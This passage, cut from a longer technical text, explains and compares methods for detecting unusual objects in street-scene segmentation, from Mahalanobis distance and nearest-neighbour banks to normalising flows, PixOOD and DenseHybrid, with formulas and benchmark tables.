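Distance to the mean ranks the normal point as more unusual than the OOD point, so any threshold low enough to catch the OOD point also flags the normal one. Mahalanobis distance corrects the order by dividing the distance in each direction by the spread in that direction. Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance to the closest stored example, not to the mean. The stored examples here are at (−3, 0), (−2, 0) and so on up to (3, 0).

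### One Gaussian per class

The Mahalanobis distance of a feature vector z from a class is

d(z) = √[ (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) ]

Here μ is the mean of the class and Σ is its covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each number and how much each pair varies together. If the numbers vary independently, the formula divides each number's difference from the mean by that number's standard deviation. Values spread evenly from −3 to 3 have a variance of 6²/12 = 3 and a standard deviation of 1.73, so the normal point's distance is 2.8 / 1.73 = 1.6. The OOD point's distance is 1 / 0.2 = 5. With several classes, the detector computes the distance to each and keeps the smallest.

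The distance comes from the Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. For vectors of D numbers, the logarithm of the Gaussian density is

log p(z) = −½ [ d(z)² + D log(2π) + log |Σ| ]

The last term is larger for a class with a wide spread, so ranking pixels by density can give a different order from ranking them by distance.

With 384 numbers per vector, each class's covariance matrix has 384 × 384 = 147,456 entries. Storing the matrices for nineteen classes takes about 2.8 million numbers, or 11 megabytes at four bytes each, and scoring one patch against all of them takes roughly 2.8 million multiplications. Neither the storage nor the computation per patch grows with the number of training images.

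Estimating the covariance matrix takes many examples. PROWL's 20 vectors per class would not be enough, because 20 vectors can vary in at most 19 independent directions. The estimated variance in the other 365 directions would be zero, so the matrix would have no inverse. Storing every patch of the 20 objects instead of one average per object would provide many more vectors, although patches of the same object tend to resemble one another.

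A single Gaussian also assumes that the features of a class form one oval cloud. Suppose the normal features instead form two clumps, around (−3, 0) and (3, 0), each with a spread of 0.2. The mean is again (0, 0), where there are no normal features, yet this point has a Mahalanobis distance of 0 and so counts as more normal than either clump. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) ran a statistical test on the features of an image classifier and found that those of each class did not follow a Gaussian distribution.

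### Several Gaussians per class

A Gaussian mixture describes a class with M clouds instead of one:

p(z) = Σ_m π_m N(z; μ_m, Σ_m)

N is the Gaussian density of one cloud, and π_m is the share of the features that belong to it. The anomaly score is −log p(z). Two clouds fit the two clumps well, and the empty spot at (0, 0) is then 15 standard deviations from the nearest cloud. Storage and running time grow in proportion to M, the number of clouds, which the user has to choose or estimate.

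GMMSeg, a segmentation network from 2022, applies such mixtures to street scenes. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (Galesso, Argus and Brox, 2022) lists its AP on Fishyscapes Lost & Found as 55.6% and its FPR95 as 6.6%. The paper's own detector, which uses nearest neighbours, had a better AP (62.2%) but a worse FPR95 (8.9%). The two detectors use different networks, so the comparison can't show whether mixtures or nearest neighbours describe the features better.

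### Nearest neighbours

PROWL already performs a small nearest-neighbour search over its 380 object averages, but a small bank separates normal from OOD less clearly than a larger one. In the example of the line, a bank with only (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 0) would put the normal point at a distance of 0.8 and the OOD point only slightly farther away, at 1.0. With seven examples, the distances are 0.2 and 1.0.

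*AnomalyDINO* (Damm, Laszkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) skips the averaging and stores every patch of the reference images in a bank. It looks for defects in industrial products, such as scratched screws, using frozen DINOv2 features and a score of 1 minus the highest cosine similarity. An image of 448 × 448 pixels adds 1,024 vectors to the bank. With one faultless reference image per product, the method reached an AUROC of 96.6% on the inspection dataset MVTec-AD. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen defective image scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. The method adds rotated copies of the reference image to make the bank more varied, and for many products it masks out the background, since a few reference images cannot cover all the background's natural variation. A street detector cannot mask out the background, because most of its ordinary patches are there.

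A single nearest example may be a mislabelled or freakish one. Sun and colleagues therefore use the distance to the k-th nearest:

r_k(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

The distance from a feature vector z to its k-th nearest stored vector does not depend on exactly where the k − 1 nearer vectors lie. It also gives a rough estimate of density. If there are N stored vectors and the k-th nearest is at distance r from z, then k of the N lie in a ball of radius r around z, and the density there is about k / (N × the volume of the ball). A larger distance therefore means a lower density. This estimate assumes nothing about the shape of the cloud of stored vectors.

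Sun and colleagues first scale every vector to length 1. For such vectors, the squared straight-line distance equals 2 − 2 cos(a, b), so it ranks neighbours in the same order as cosine similarity. They compared their nearest-neighbour method with Mahalanobis distance on the same classifier, trained on the ten classes of small photographs in CIFAR-10. They define FPR95 the other way round from the road benchmarks, as the share of OOD images that pass as normal when the threshold accepts 95% of normal images. Averaged over five sets of OOD images, FPR95 was 29.2% for nearest neighbours and 37.9% for Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance did much better on photographs of house numbers (9.2% against 28.0%) but much worse on photographs of places (83.5% against 47.8%).

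### cDNP on street scenes

Galesso and colleagues applied nearest neighbours to road scenes with a detector called combined Deep Neighbor Proximity (cDNP). They note that Blum and colleagues had already included a similar method in Fishyscapes, where it did worse than most of the simple baselines. Galesso and colleagues attribute that result to the choice of features.

Their method starts with a segmentation network trained on labelled street scenes. They pass the training images through its encoder and keep N = 100,000 patch vectors. For each patch of a new image, the score is the average straight-line distance to its three nearest neighbours in this bank:

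s(z) = ⅓ (r₁ + r₂ + r₃)

Using more than three neighbours made the results worse. The "combined" in cDNP's name refers to a second score, computed from the sum of the exponentials of the network's logits. This sum is low where no class fits. Galesso and colleagues scale each score using its extreme values on the training set, then add the two. This scaling lets cDNP give low scores throughout an image of an ordinary street, which rescaling within each image would not.

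The bank stores 384 numbers per vector and takes up 154 megabytes, compared with about 0.6 megabytes for PROWL's bank. An exhaustive search computes 360 million distances for the 3,600 patches of a 1280 × 720 image. Galesso and colleagues tried choosing the stored vectors with an algorithm that covers the feature space evenly, but random selection worked about as well once the bank was large. Accuracy was still rising at a million vectors, but they judged the search too slow at that size to be attractive.

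Without negative data, cDNP with a ViT-B transformer reached an AP of 85.6% and an FPR95 of 9.8% on RoadAnomaly, and 88.9% and 11.4% on AnomalyTrack. It was weaker on ObstacleTrack, where its AP was 72.7%, compared with 87.1% for DenseHybrid. Galesso and colleagues attribute this to the coarse grid of patches, since small obstacles barely fill a patch.

### Why the type of network mattered

The same search gave very different results with different encoders. Galesso and colleagues tested two convolutional networks, which build features by applying small filters across the image, and two transformers, in which each patch can draw information from every other patch.

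| Encoder | Type | AP, logits only | AP, distances only | AP, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Convolutional | 28.6% | 27.8% | 33.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | 40.0% | 40.9% | 46.7% |
| MiT-B2 | Transformer with convolutions | 69.6% | 72.6% | 77.9% |
| ViT-S | Transformer | 56.4% | 79.5% | 79.8% |

On RoadAnomaly, distances did about as well as logits for the convolutional networks and 23 points better for ViT-S. Combining the two scores usually helped, but on StreetHazards it lowered the AP of ViT-S from 45.7% with distances alone to 43.9%, so Galesso and colleagues overstate the result when they call the combination better on every benchmark.

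A transformer's self-attention layer computes three vectors for each patch: a query, a key and a value. To update a patch, the layer combines the values of all patches, giving more weight to those whose keys better match the patch's query. Any of the three vectors, or the final output of the layer's block, can serve as a feature vector. In the last layer of ViT-B, distances between keys gave an AP of 85.4%, queries and values about 78%, and block outputs 71.6%. The gap between attention vectors and block outputs was wider for MiT-B2, where the three attention vectors gave 76% to 79% and the output 48.6%.

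Attention compares queries with keys, and Galesso and colleagues believe this makes the vectors good for comparison, though they concede that it is hard to prove. The layer compares them using a dot product, which depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions. That may be why cosine similarity, which ignores length, reached an AP of only 80.7% on the same keys, compared with 85.8% for straight-line distance. Raw DINOv2 features may behave differently, because most of their meaning is thought to lie in their direction.

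Attention heads are the second part of the explanation. A transformer divides its query, key and value vectors into equal groups of numbers, called heads, and makes comparisons separately within each one. ViT-S has six heads of 64 numbers each. Galesso and colleagues retrained it with different numbers of heads, keeping the total vector length at 384. They also divided the features of ConvNeXt-T into groups that the network processed separately.

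| Heads or groups | ViT-S, AP | ViT-S, mean IoU on known classes | ConvNeXt-T, AP | ConvNeXt-T, mean IoU on known classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 63% | 31% | 76% |
| 2 | 69% | 66% | 39% | 76% |
| 3 | 71% | 67% | 44% | 75% |
| 4 | 69% | 69% | 37% | 75% |
| 6 | 80% | 71% | 34% | 75% |

With one head, the transformer lost most of its advantage. It also became worse at ordinary segmentation, so part of the drop may reflect a weaker network. The convolutional results are clearer evidence, because using three groups raised the AP by 13 points while segmentation hardly changed. Even so, the best ConvNeXt-T trailed a ViT-S with two heads by 25 points.

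Galesso and colleagues connect the effect to the "curse of dimensionality". As feature vectors gain dimensions, the distances to the nearest and farthest stored examples become similar, so the nearest neighbours become less informative. The distances they measured did not converge in this way, but reducing the number of dimensions improved the results for ConvNeXt-T and not for ViT-S. This fits the idea that high dimensionality did more harm to ConvNeXt-T's convolutional features.

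Labels also contributed. When Galesso and colleagues replaced their label-trained ViT-B with one trained by the original DINO method, which uses no labels, AP on RoadAnomaly fell by about 18 points to 67.8%. This was still well above the AP of the convolutional networks trained on labelled streets.

### Choosing the layer

An encoder produces features at every layer, and the last layer is not always the best one to store. Early layers respond to edges and textures, so a brown deer and a brown wall may produce similar features. The final layers are closest to the network's training task and may have dropped details irrelevant to it.

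Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested six of the 24 layers of a large DINOv2 encoder. Layers 16 and 21 worked better than layers 1, 6, 12 and 24, the last layer. The evidence is limited because they used AnomalyTrack's validation set, which has only ten images, and trained a small classifier on each layer's features, using negative data, instead of measuring distances. The best layer for a trained classifier may not be the best for plain distances.

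The convolutional networks used by Galesso and colleagues followed a similar pattern. Distances in the four stages of ConvNeXt-T gave APs of 17.0%, 17.2%, 32.5% and 27.9%. For the transformers, they chose the last layer, where queries, keys and values all performed better than the layer's output. The choice of vectors within a layer can therefore matter as much as the choice of layer.

### Clustering without a record of what is normal

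*Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation with Foundation Models* (Nayal, Salloum and colleagues, 2025) tests whether good features make a stored bank unnecessary. If the patches of a deer resemble one another and nothing else in the picture, a clustering algorithm should separate them. The paper uses InternImage, a large convolutional network that others had already fine-tuned on Cityscapes.

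One method groups the feature vectors of each test image into five clusters with K-means, which repeatedly assigns every vector to the nearest cluster centre and moves each centre to the average of its vectors. It uses five clusters because most street images contain four or five classes, and the extra cluster leaves room for something unusual. A pixel counts as uncertain if its largest logit is below 1.5, and a cluster counts as OOD if more than 30% of its pixels are uncertain.

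On RoadAnomaly this gave an AP of 50.0% and an FPR95 of 61.6%, compared with 37.3% and 70.4% for the smaller version of the network. Nayal and colleagues call the method naive and its results promising, but an FPR95 of 61.6% means that catching 95% of OOD pixels requires flagging most of the ordinary ones. They suspect that normal and unusual features overlap in complex scenes.

A more basic weakness is that clustering only finds groups within one image, and the features of a single image don't indicate which group is unusual. The method relies entirely on the logits to decide that, even though features were introduced because of the logits' faults. cDNP also needs no extra training on top of its segmentation network, and its AP on the same images is 35 points higher. Both methods reuse a network trained on Cityscapes labels, so cDNP's bank of normal examples probably explains much of the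 gap, along with the different encoders.

### Normalising flows

A normalising flow learns the shape of the normal features instead of storing examples or assuming a Gaussian. It is a neural network that maps each feature vector x to another vector u of the same length, in such a way that the mapping can be reversed. Training adjusts the mapping until normal features land in a plain Gaussian cloud. The density of the original vector is then

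log p(x) = log p_U(u) + log |det(∂u/∂x)|

The first term is the Gaussian density at the mapped point, and the second corrects for stretching. If a one-dimensional flow doubles every number, two points that were 1 apart end up 2 apart. The original points were therefore packed twice as densely as the mapped points, so the correction is log 2.

Computing the correction for an arbitrary mapping of 1,024 numbers would be slow. Flows therefore use coupling blocks, which leave some of the numbers unchanged and calculate from them how to scale and shift the others. The correction is then the sum of the logarithms of the scaling factors. Only the network's weights are stored, however many training images were used, and scoring an image takes one pass through the blocks.

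Blum and colleagues included a flow on segmentation features in Fishyscapes under the name "embedding density". *FlowCLAS* (Lee, Leveugle and colleagues, 2024) is a more recent version with 16 coupling blocks on top of a large DINOv2 encoder. It reached an AP of 93.0% and an FPR95 of 3.3% on RoadAnomaly, clearly better than cDNP.

Most of that success comes from negative data, which Lee and colleagues create by pasting objects from COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, into the training scenes. An added contrastive loss pulls the flow's outputs for normal patches together and pushes them away from its outputs for pasted objects. In a smaller version of the model, the flow trained on normal features alone had an AP of 57.8% and an FPR95 of 23.7%. Adding the pasted objects and the additional losses improved these to 90.6% and 5.0%.

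The final score also uses only part of the density formula:

anomaly score = 1 − exp[ (1/C) log p_U(u) ]

C is the length of the vector. The score omits the correction for stretching, so it measures how far a patch lands from the centre of the Gaussian cloud rather than how common its features are. This is sensible because the contrastive loss used in training acts on where patches land. But it also makes FlowCLAS weak evidence for density models themselves.

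Better features do not automatically help a flow. Lee and colleagues tested FastFlow, an older flow for industrial inspection, on simulated images from a space station. Its AP fell from 29.2% with its usual encoder to 13.5% with DINOv2. They suggest that the distribution of DINOv2 features is too complicated for FastFlow to learn. By contrast, FlowCLAS had an AP of 81.0% on Fishyscapes Lost & Found with DINOv2 and only 15.0% with the original DINO, although the two encoders have nearly the same architecture. Lee and colleagues attribute this improvement to DINOv2's much larger and more varied training set.

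### Diffusion on features

Diffusion models, best known for generating images, can also model normal features. Training adds random noise to normal feature vectors and teaches a network to estimate the direction back to the clean vectors. If the network estimates this direction poorly for a vector, that vector is probably unusual.

DOoD, a later detector from Galesso's group, does this for each pixel with a small network. Nayal and colleagues report that it trains only on the features of known classes and derives its scores from how well the network does this estimation. On RoadAnomaly, they list an AP of 89.1% and an FPR95 of 8.8%, both slightly better than cDNP, which also uses no negative data. DOoD again stores only the network's weights, so it doesn't need the bank of 100,000 vectors.

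A diffusion model can also provide an actual density. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, follow a vector z₀ as the model gradually carries it to a point z₁ in a simple noise distribution, and add up the stretching along the way:

log p(z₀) = log p₁(z₁) + ∫₀¹ ∇·f(z_t, t) dt

The function f gives the direction and speed of movement at time t, and its divergence ∇·f measures how fast nearby points spread apart. The formula is the same as the flow's, but with infinitely many tiny steps in place of 16 blocks. Training took about 12 minutes on a single graphics card, and scoring ran at 1,500 vectors per second. Ding and colleagues score one vector per image. Scoring the 3,600 patches of a street image at the same rate would take 2.4 seconds, which is far too long for a moving car.

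Modelling the features with diffusion gained little over using nearest neighbours. With ImageNet photographs as normal data and a frozen DINOv2 encoder, the average AUROC over four OOD sets was 93.2% for diffusion and 93.1% for nearest neighbours. With MAE, another encoder trained without labels, the figures dropped to 63.8% and 66.6%, a much larger change than the difference between the two methods.

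### PixOOD's decision for each class

With all of these scores, a single threshold can still be too strict for fences and too lenient for roads. PixOOD, a detector by Vojíř and colleagues, addresses this problem. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

A frozen DINOv2 encoder supplies the feature vector z of each patch. For every class c, PixOOD computes two numbers. The first is a logit from a small trained network. The second is the distance from z to the nearest of 1,000 prototypes for that class, which a form of K-means has selected from the training patches. The patch is now a point on a plane, with one such plane per class:

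z_c = (logit for c, distance to the nearest prototype of c)

PixOOD fits a Gaussian to the points of normal patches on each plane and computes a ratio r, which compares this density with a reference density for OOD patches. It then converts the ratio into a rank. F_c(r) is the share of the class's normal training patches whose ratio is no higher than r. The final score is

anomaly score = 1 − max_c F_c(r(z_c))

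A fence patch whose ratio is at least as high as those of 30% of ordinary fence patches has a rank of 0.30 for "fence", however large its raw distance. Its anomaly score is 0.70 unless another class fits better. At a threshold of 0.95, PixOOD flags a patch only if its rank is below 0.05 for every class. At most about 5% of the training patches of any class rank that low for their own class, so PixOOD falsely flags at most about 5% of each class's patches, as long as new images resemble the training data.

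Nineteen classes with 1,000 prototypes each make 19,000 vectors, 50 times as many as in PROWL's bank but less than a fifth of cDNP's. The final decision depends on only two numbers per class, so de Martino and colleagues speed it up by computing the score in advance at 200 × 200 points on each plane and looking up values between them. Together with other software changes, this raised the speed on a small computer for vehicles from about 4 images per second to as many as 75, for images reduced to 640 pixels wide.

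PixOOD's accuracy varies widely between test sets. Hölle and colleagues list an AP of 96.4% on RoadAnomaly, the best in their comparison, but only 68.9% on AnomalyTrack, with an FPR95 of 54.3%, even though the two sets share some images. On LostAndFound, de Martino and colleagues measured an AP of 87.5% with a small DINOv2 encoder when they scored only the road area. When they scored the full frame, the AP fell to 0.2%, because almost all of the pixels with the highest anomaly scores were false alarms beside the road. The full-frame test is somewhat harsh, because it treats everything off the road as normal, including things that fit none of the 19 classes. Still, a car using this detector would need to locate the road before it could rely on the alarms.

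### Relations between patches

Every detector described so far scores a patch using only that patch's feature vector. The encoder mixes some information from the surroundings into this vector, but the score does not directly account for the patch's position or its neighbours. This is how the fallen tree on the railway could pass as vegetation.

Erdil, Schulthess and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Autoregressive Modeling of DINOv3 Embeddings for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, model the neighbours explicitly. Their network reads the grid of DINOv3 features row by row from the top left, and predicts each vector from those before it. The density of the whole grid F is the product of these predictions:

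p(F) = Π p(F_ij | all earlier patches)

The anomaly score of a patch is the negative logarithm of its own factor. With the chosen distribution, this ranks patches exactly as 1 − cos(μ_ij, F_ij) does. This is the simple cosine score, except that the network predicts a new prototype, μ_ij, for each patch from its surroundings. Masked filters hide the later patches, so the network can score the whole grid in one pass.

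Erdil and colleagues compared the method with several others on medical images, training only on healthy tissue. PaDiM models normal features with Gaussians, DINO-DPMM with a mixture, and CFLOW with a normalising flow.

| Detector | Model of normal features | Time per image | Memory | AP on brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaDiM | Gaussian | 129 ms | 3.7 GB | 7.0% |
| DINO-DPMM | Mixture | 149 ms | 1.4 GB | 48.1% |
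| AnomalyDINO | Nearest neighbour | 585 ms | 11.3 GB | 69.5% |
| CFLOW | Normalising flow | 219 ms | 0.9 GB | 35.0% |
| Erdil and colleagues | Prediction from earlier patches | 15 ms | 0.2 GB | 73.9% |

The time and memory figures are for retinal scans and include the encoder. PaDiM uses an older convolutional encoder, so its low AP is not due only to the Gaussian. DINO-DPMM and AnomalyDINO use the same DINOv3 encoder as the new method. DINO-DPMM's mixture model saves most of the memory and time that AnomalyDINO needs, but its AP is 21 points lower. The new method did not always perform best. Its AP on retinal scans was 60.4%, slightly below AnomalyDINO's 63.4%, and it found little on liver scans, where its AP was 6.2%.

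Predicting from neighbours can also make an unusual object look normal. Adjacent patches resemble each other, so a network can do well in training by copying a neighbouring patch. Inside a large tumour, the neighbouring patches are also tumour, so copying still predicts the patch well. Erdil and colleagues countered this by spacing out the points that each filter reads, which forces the network to use more distant patches. This raised the AP from 57.9% to 73.9% on brain scans, but made the results slightly worse on the liver and retinal scans.

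The method was tested on scans and industrial products, where normal images look much alike. Street scenes vary far more. A pedestrian stepping out from behind a van is normal but hard to predict from the patches above and to the left. A deer close to the camera is unusual, but its patches may be easy to predict, because it can fill hundreds of them and most have other deer patches as neighbours.

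## Training with examples of the abnormal: DenseHybrid

A model of normal features can be trained without pictures of unusual objects such as deer or crates, but nothing in its training prevents it from giving a deer a high density. Training raises the density of normal examples, and some of that density spreads to regions with no normal examples, which is called over-generalisation. The alternative is to train a classifier to tell normal pixels from negative examples, which stand in for unusual objects. It can draw an accurate boundary near the negative examples, but its training does not determine its output for objects unlike any of them.

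Each approach did badly alone in the comparison that Grcić and colleagues published with DenseHybrid in 2022. Embedding density, the normalising flow from Fishyscapes, had an AP of 37.5% on AnomalyTrack and 0.8% on ObstacleTrack. A segmentation network with an extra class for unknown objects scored 36.6% and 10.4%. DenseHybrid combines the two approaches on the premise that they make different errors.

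*Hybrid Open-set Segmentation with Synthetic Negative Data* (Grcić and Šegvić, 2023), an extended version of the work, illustrates the premise with points on a plane. At the threshold that catches 95% of the abnormal points, the classifier wrongly flags 26.5% of the normal points, the density model 21.5%, and the combination 14.5%.

They also work out when averaging two scores beats using the better one alone. Suppose the errors of the two scores average zero and are independent, with mean squared errors of 1 and α. The average of the scores then has a mean squared error of (1 + α)/4, which is below 1 as long as α is below 3, so a second score can help even if it is much worse than the first. The limit on α is lower when both scores tend to err on the same pixels. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, α has to be below about 1.7. DenseHybrid faces a lower limit of this kind because its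 two scores use the same features and their errors are moderately correlated.

### Reading the logits as a density

DenseHybrid gets its density from numbers that a segmentation network computes anyway. For each pixel the network has a logit s_y for every known class y. Following earlier work on image classifiers, Grcić and colleagues treat the exponential of each logit as an unnormalised joint density of the image content x and the class:

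p(x, y) = exp(s_y) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the density total 1 over all possible images and classes. Nobody can compute it, because that would mean running the network on every possible image. Adding up the classes gives the likelihood of the image content alone:

p(x) = (1/Z) Σ_y exp(s_y)

Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels Z and gives the ordinary softmax probability of class y, so the new interpretation does not change the classification.

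Summing the exponentials of the logits recovers information that softmax discards. Softmax turns the toy network's logits (4, 2, 1) and (0, −2, −3) into the same probabilities, but their exponentials add up to 64.7 and 1.19, so the first pixel has about 55 times the likelihood of the second. The logarithm of this sum, called the log-sum-exp, is 4.17 for the first pixel and 0.17 for the second. cDNP uses the same sum with logits from ordinary training, whereas DenseHybrid trains the logits to separate normal pixels from negatives.

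### The hybrid score

The classifier half of DenseHybrid is a small additional output branch, or head. It takes the features from which the network computes its logits, passes them through one small layer and a sigmoid, and returns P(outlier), the probability that the pixel belongs to the negative data. The anomaly score is the logarithm of P(outlier) / p(x). Without Z, this becomes

anomaly score = ln P(outlier) − ln Σ_y exp(s_y)

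Leaving out Z shifts every score by the same amount, ln Z. The ranking of the pixels stays the same, so AP and FPR95 do too. Any threshold on the scores has to shift by the same amount.

Three pixels show how the terms combine:

| Pixel | Logits | Log-sum-exp | P(outlier) | ln P(outlier) | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 8, 1, 0 | 8.0 | 0.02 | −3.9 | −11.9 |
| Object that resembles the negatives | 2, 1.5, 1 | 2.7 | 0.30 | −1.2 | −3.9 |
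| Object unlike any negative | 2, 1.5, 1 | 2.7 | 0.02 | −3.9 | −6.6 |

The outlier head gives the last object the same probability as the road, so a detector that used only this head would miss it. However, the object's logits are low, so its score is 5.3 higher than the road's. A threshold of −7 flags both objects but not the road.

One term can't always correct an error in the other. Because ln P(outlier) is never above 0, a crate with the road's logits scores at most −8.0, even if the outlier head gives it a probability of 1. At a threshold of −7 the detector misses it. ln P(outlier) also has no lower limit. If the head gave the last object in the table a probability of 0.00001 instead of 0.02, the object would score −14.2, which is lower than the clear road's score. The detector can therefore catch an unfamiliar object that the outlier head misses only if the head's probability isn't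 too close to 0.

### Pasting and training

To make negative pixels, Grcić and colleagues cut objects out of ADE20k, a dataset of labelled everyday scenes, and paste them into street images:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + pad(x⁻, m)

Here x is the street image, x⁻ is the object, and the mask m is 1 where the object goes and 0 elsewhere. The padding positions the object in the larger image. The class labels under the object become void, so training does not teach the network to classify a pasted sofa as "road".

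The technique comes from an earlier paper by the same group, *Dense outlier detection and open-set recognition based on training with noisy negative images* (Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues, 2021). They pasted patches at random positions so that the network would learn the borders between normal and abnormal pixels. They call their negatives noisy because a general collection of photographs also contains some known objects. A pasted patch with a car in it would teach the network that cars are abnormal, unless the many correctly labelled cars in the street scenes outweigh it.

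The training loss has a part for each task. Cross-entropy on the normal pixels keeps the network good at its known classes. A second cross-entropy trains the outlier head to separate normal from pasted pixels. The remaining part should raise the likelihood of normal pixels and lower that of pasted ones:

L = −E_in[ln p(x)] + E_out[ln p(x)]

E_in is the average over normal pixels and E_out the average over pasted ones. Since ln p(x) equals the log-sum-exp minus ln Z, the loss contains ln Z once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and it cancels:

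L = −E_in[ln Σ_y exp(s_y)] + E_out[ln Σ_y exp(s_y)]

Without the negatives, ln Z would remain, and training would have to estimate its effect by repeatedly sampling images from the model. Grcić and colleagues consider this infeasible for large images.

They then replace this loss with a simpler one that is never smaller. The log-sum-exp of a set of logits is at least as large as the largest of them, which in turn is at least as large as the logit of the correct class. Hence

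L ≤ −E_in[s_y] + E_out[ln Σ_y exp(s_y)]

where y is the correct class. Any training that lowers the right-hand side also lowers the ceiling on L. For the road pixel in the table the replacement costs almost nothing, because its log-sum-exp is 8.001 and its correct logit is 8. It is looser where the classifier is unsure.

The term −s_y already occurs in the ordinary cross-entropy, so Grcić and colleagues do not add it a second time. The complete loss is

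−E_in[ln P(y|x) + ln P(inlier)] − β · E_out[ln P(outlier) − ln Σ_y exp(s_y)]

with P(inlier) = 1 − P(outlier). The factor β controls how strongly the negatives influence the network.

After this last simplification, only the pasted objects act directly on the overall level of the logits, and they only push it down. The ordinary cross-entropy depends only on the differences between logits, so it need not raise p(x) for normal pixels, although Grcić and colleagues argue that it does so by raising the correct logit. For example, the logits (8, 1, 0) and (0, −7, −8) give the same cross-entropy, but their log-sum-exps are about 8 and 0. Subtracting an ever larger constant from every logit of every pixel would lower the complete loss without limit. This would neither harm nor help detection, since the ranking would stay the same.

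So p(x) is a score that training has pushed down wherever the negatives lie, rather than a density fitted to normal features as in the previous methods. Whether it is also low for an object unlike the negatives depends on how the network generalises. Hendrycks and colleagues found that unfamiliar objects tend to get low logits even from networks that never trained on negatives, which gives some reason to hope that it will be.

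### Results in 2022

Grcić and colleagues started from trained segmentation networks and trained them for another ten epochs on images with pasted objects. For StreetHazards, they used a network trained on that dataset. For AnomalyTrack and ObstacleTrack, they used street scenes from Cityscapes and from Vistas and WildDash 2, which are more varied. Part of the accuracy on AnomalyTrack and ObstacleTrack may therefore come from training on a wider range of normal scenes.

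| Test set | DenseHybrid, AP | Best other AP | DenseHybrid, FPR95 | Best other FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnomalyTrack | 78.0% | 56.4% | 9.8% | 25.9% |
| ObstacleTrack | 87.1% | 71.3% | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | 78.7% | 82.9% | 2.1% | 4.6% |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 43.9% | 43.2% | 6.2% | 15.8% |
| Fishyscapes Static | 72.3% | 84.6% | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| StreetHazards | 30.2% | 19.7% | 13.0% | 17.3% |

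The "best other" columns give the best value any rival reached in the same comparison, so they mix several detectors. DenseHybrid had the lowest FPR95 on all six sets and the highest AP on four. The comparison omitted Maximized Entropy, a strong 2021 rival that also trains on negatives. A later table by Hölle and colleagues gives Maximized Entropy an AP of 85.5% and an FPR95 of 15.0% on AnomalyTrack. DenseHybrid produced fewer false alarms there at the 95% threshold but had a lower AP. By 2025 neither result was near the top, and the best AP on AnomalyTrack in that table is 96.3%.

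DenseHybrid adds little to the segmentation network's running time. On a desktop graphics card, it added 2.8 milliseconds to the 60.9 that the network needs for a two-megapixel image. SynBoost, its strongest rival in many of the comparisons, redraws the scene and took more than a second.

It also coped better with distance. LostAndFound includes stereo depth, which let Grcić and colleagues measure accuracy separately for each five metres of road, up to 50 metres:

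| Distance | DenseHybrid, AP | DenseHybrid, FPR95 | SynBoost, AP | SynBoost, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 m | 90.7% | 0.3% | 93.7% | 0.2% |
| 25–30 m | 89.5% | 1.4% | 65.6% | 18.8% |
| 45–50 m | 82.1% | 6.3% | 53.3% | 29.9% |

SynBoost was slightly better close to the car, but DenseHybrid's AP was 29 points higher at 45 metres and beyond, where detection leaves a driver more time to react. Distant crates cover few pixels, and DenseHybrid scores pixels at full resolution rather than on a reduced grid of features.

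### How much each half contributes

Grcić and colleagues tested the outlier head, the likelihood and the hybrid score separately on the Fishyscapes validation images. The values after ± show how much the results varied over the last three epochs of training.

| Score | AP, Lost & Found | FPR95, Lost & Found | AP, Static | FPR95, Static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier head alone | 42.9 ± 4.2% | 42.1 ± 7.0% | 47.8 ± 5.0% | 41.6 ± 8.3% |
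| Likelihood alone | 60.5 ± 2.6% | 7.4 ± 0.8% | 54.2 ± 2.1% | 6.2 ± 0.7% |
| Hybrid | 63.8 ± 2.9% | 6.1 ± 0.7% | 60.0 ± 2.0% | 4.9 ± 0.6% |

Most of the performance comes from the likelihood. Adding the outlier head raises AP by 3.3 points on the real photographs, which is about as much as the result varies from epoch to epoch, and by a clearer 5.8 points on the pasted objects. On its own, the head has an FPR95 of around 42%, which fits the worry about classifiers. Most unusual objects get a high P(outlier), but catching the last few requires a threshold so low that it also flags a large share of the ordinary street.

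The ablation does not compare training with and without negatives. The likelihood in the middle row also comes from a network trained on pasted ADE20k objects, and that training may explain much of the likelihood's success.

### Synthetic negatives

Training with real negatives can make the test unfair. If ADE20k contains the same kinds of object as the test set, the test partly measures recognition of familiar objects. Grcić and Šegvić warn that this overlap can make the results over-optimistic and lead to fatal failures in use. To avoid this, they generate the negatives from the normal images.

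A normalising flow is trained alongside the segmentation network. This flow works on image patches instead of feature vectors, and running it backwards turns random noise into a new patch. For each training image, the flow generates a patch of random size, which is pasted into the street scene, and DenseHybrid is trained on the result as before.

The flow is trained to give a high likelihood to the piece of street that the patch covered, which keeps the generated patches similar to street scenes. It is also trained to produce patches for which the segmentation network spreads its probability evenly over the known classes. Together, these goals should place the patches just outside the normal data. If DenseHybrid learns to reject everything at that border, it should also reject what lies beyond it. The patches show coloured textures but no recognisable objects, and Grcić and Šegvić concede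 that a flow trained on traffic scenes will never generate a sofa.

| Test set | AP, real negatives | AP, synthetic | FPR95, real negatives | FPR95, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnomalyTrack | 78.0% | 51.5% | 9.8% | 33.2% |
| ObstacleTrack | 87.1% | 64.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | 78.7% | 78.8% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 43.9% | 51.8% | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| Fishyscapes Static | 72.3% | 54.7% | 5.5% | 15.5% |
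| StreetHazards | 30.2% | 19.7% | 13.0% | 17.4% |

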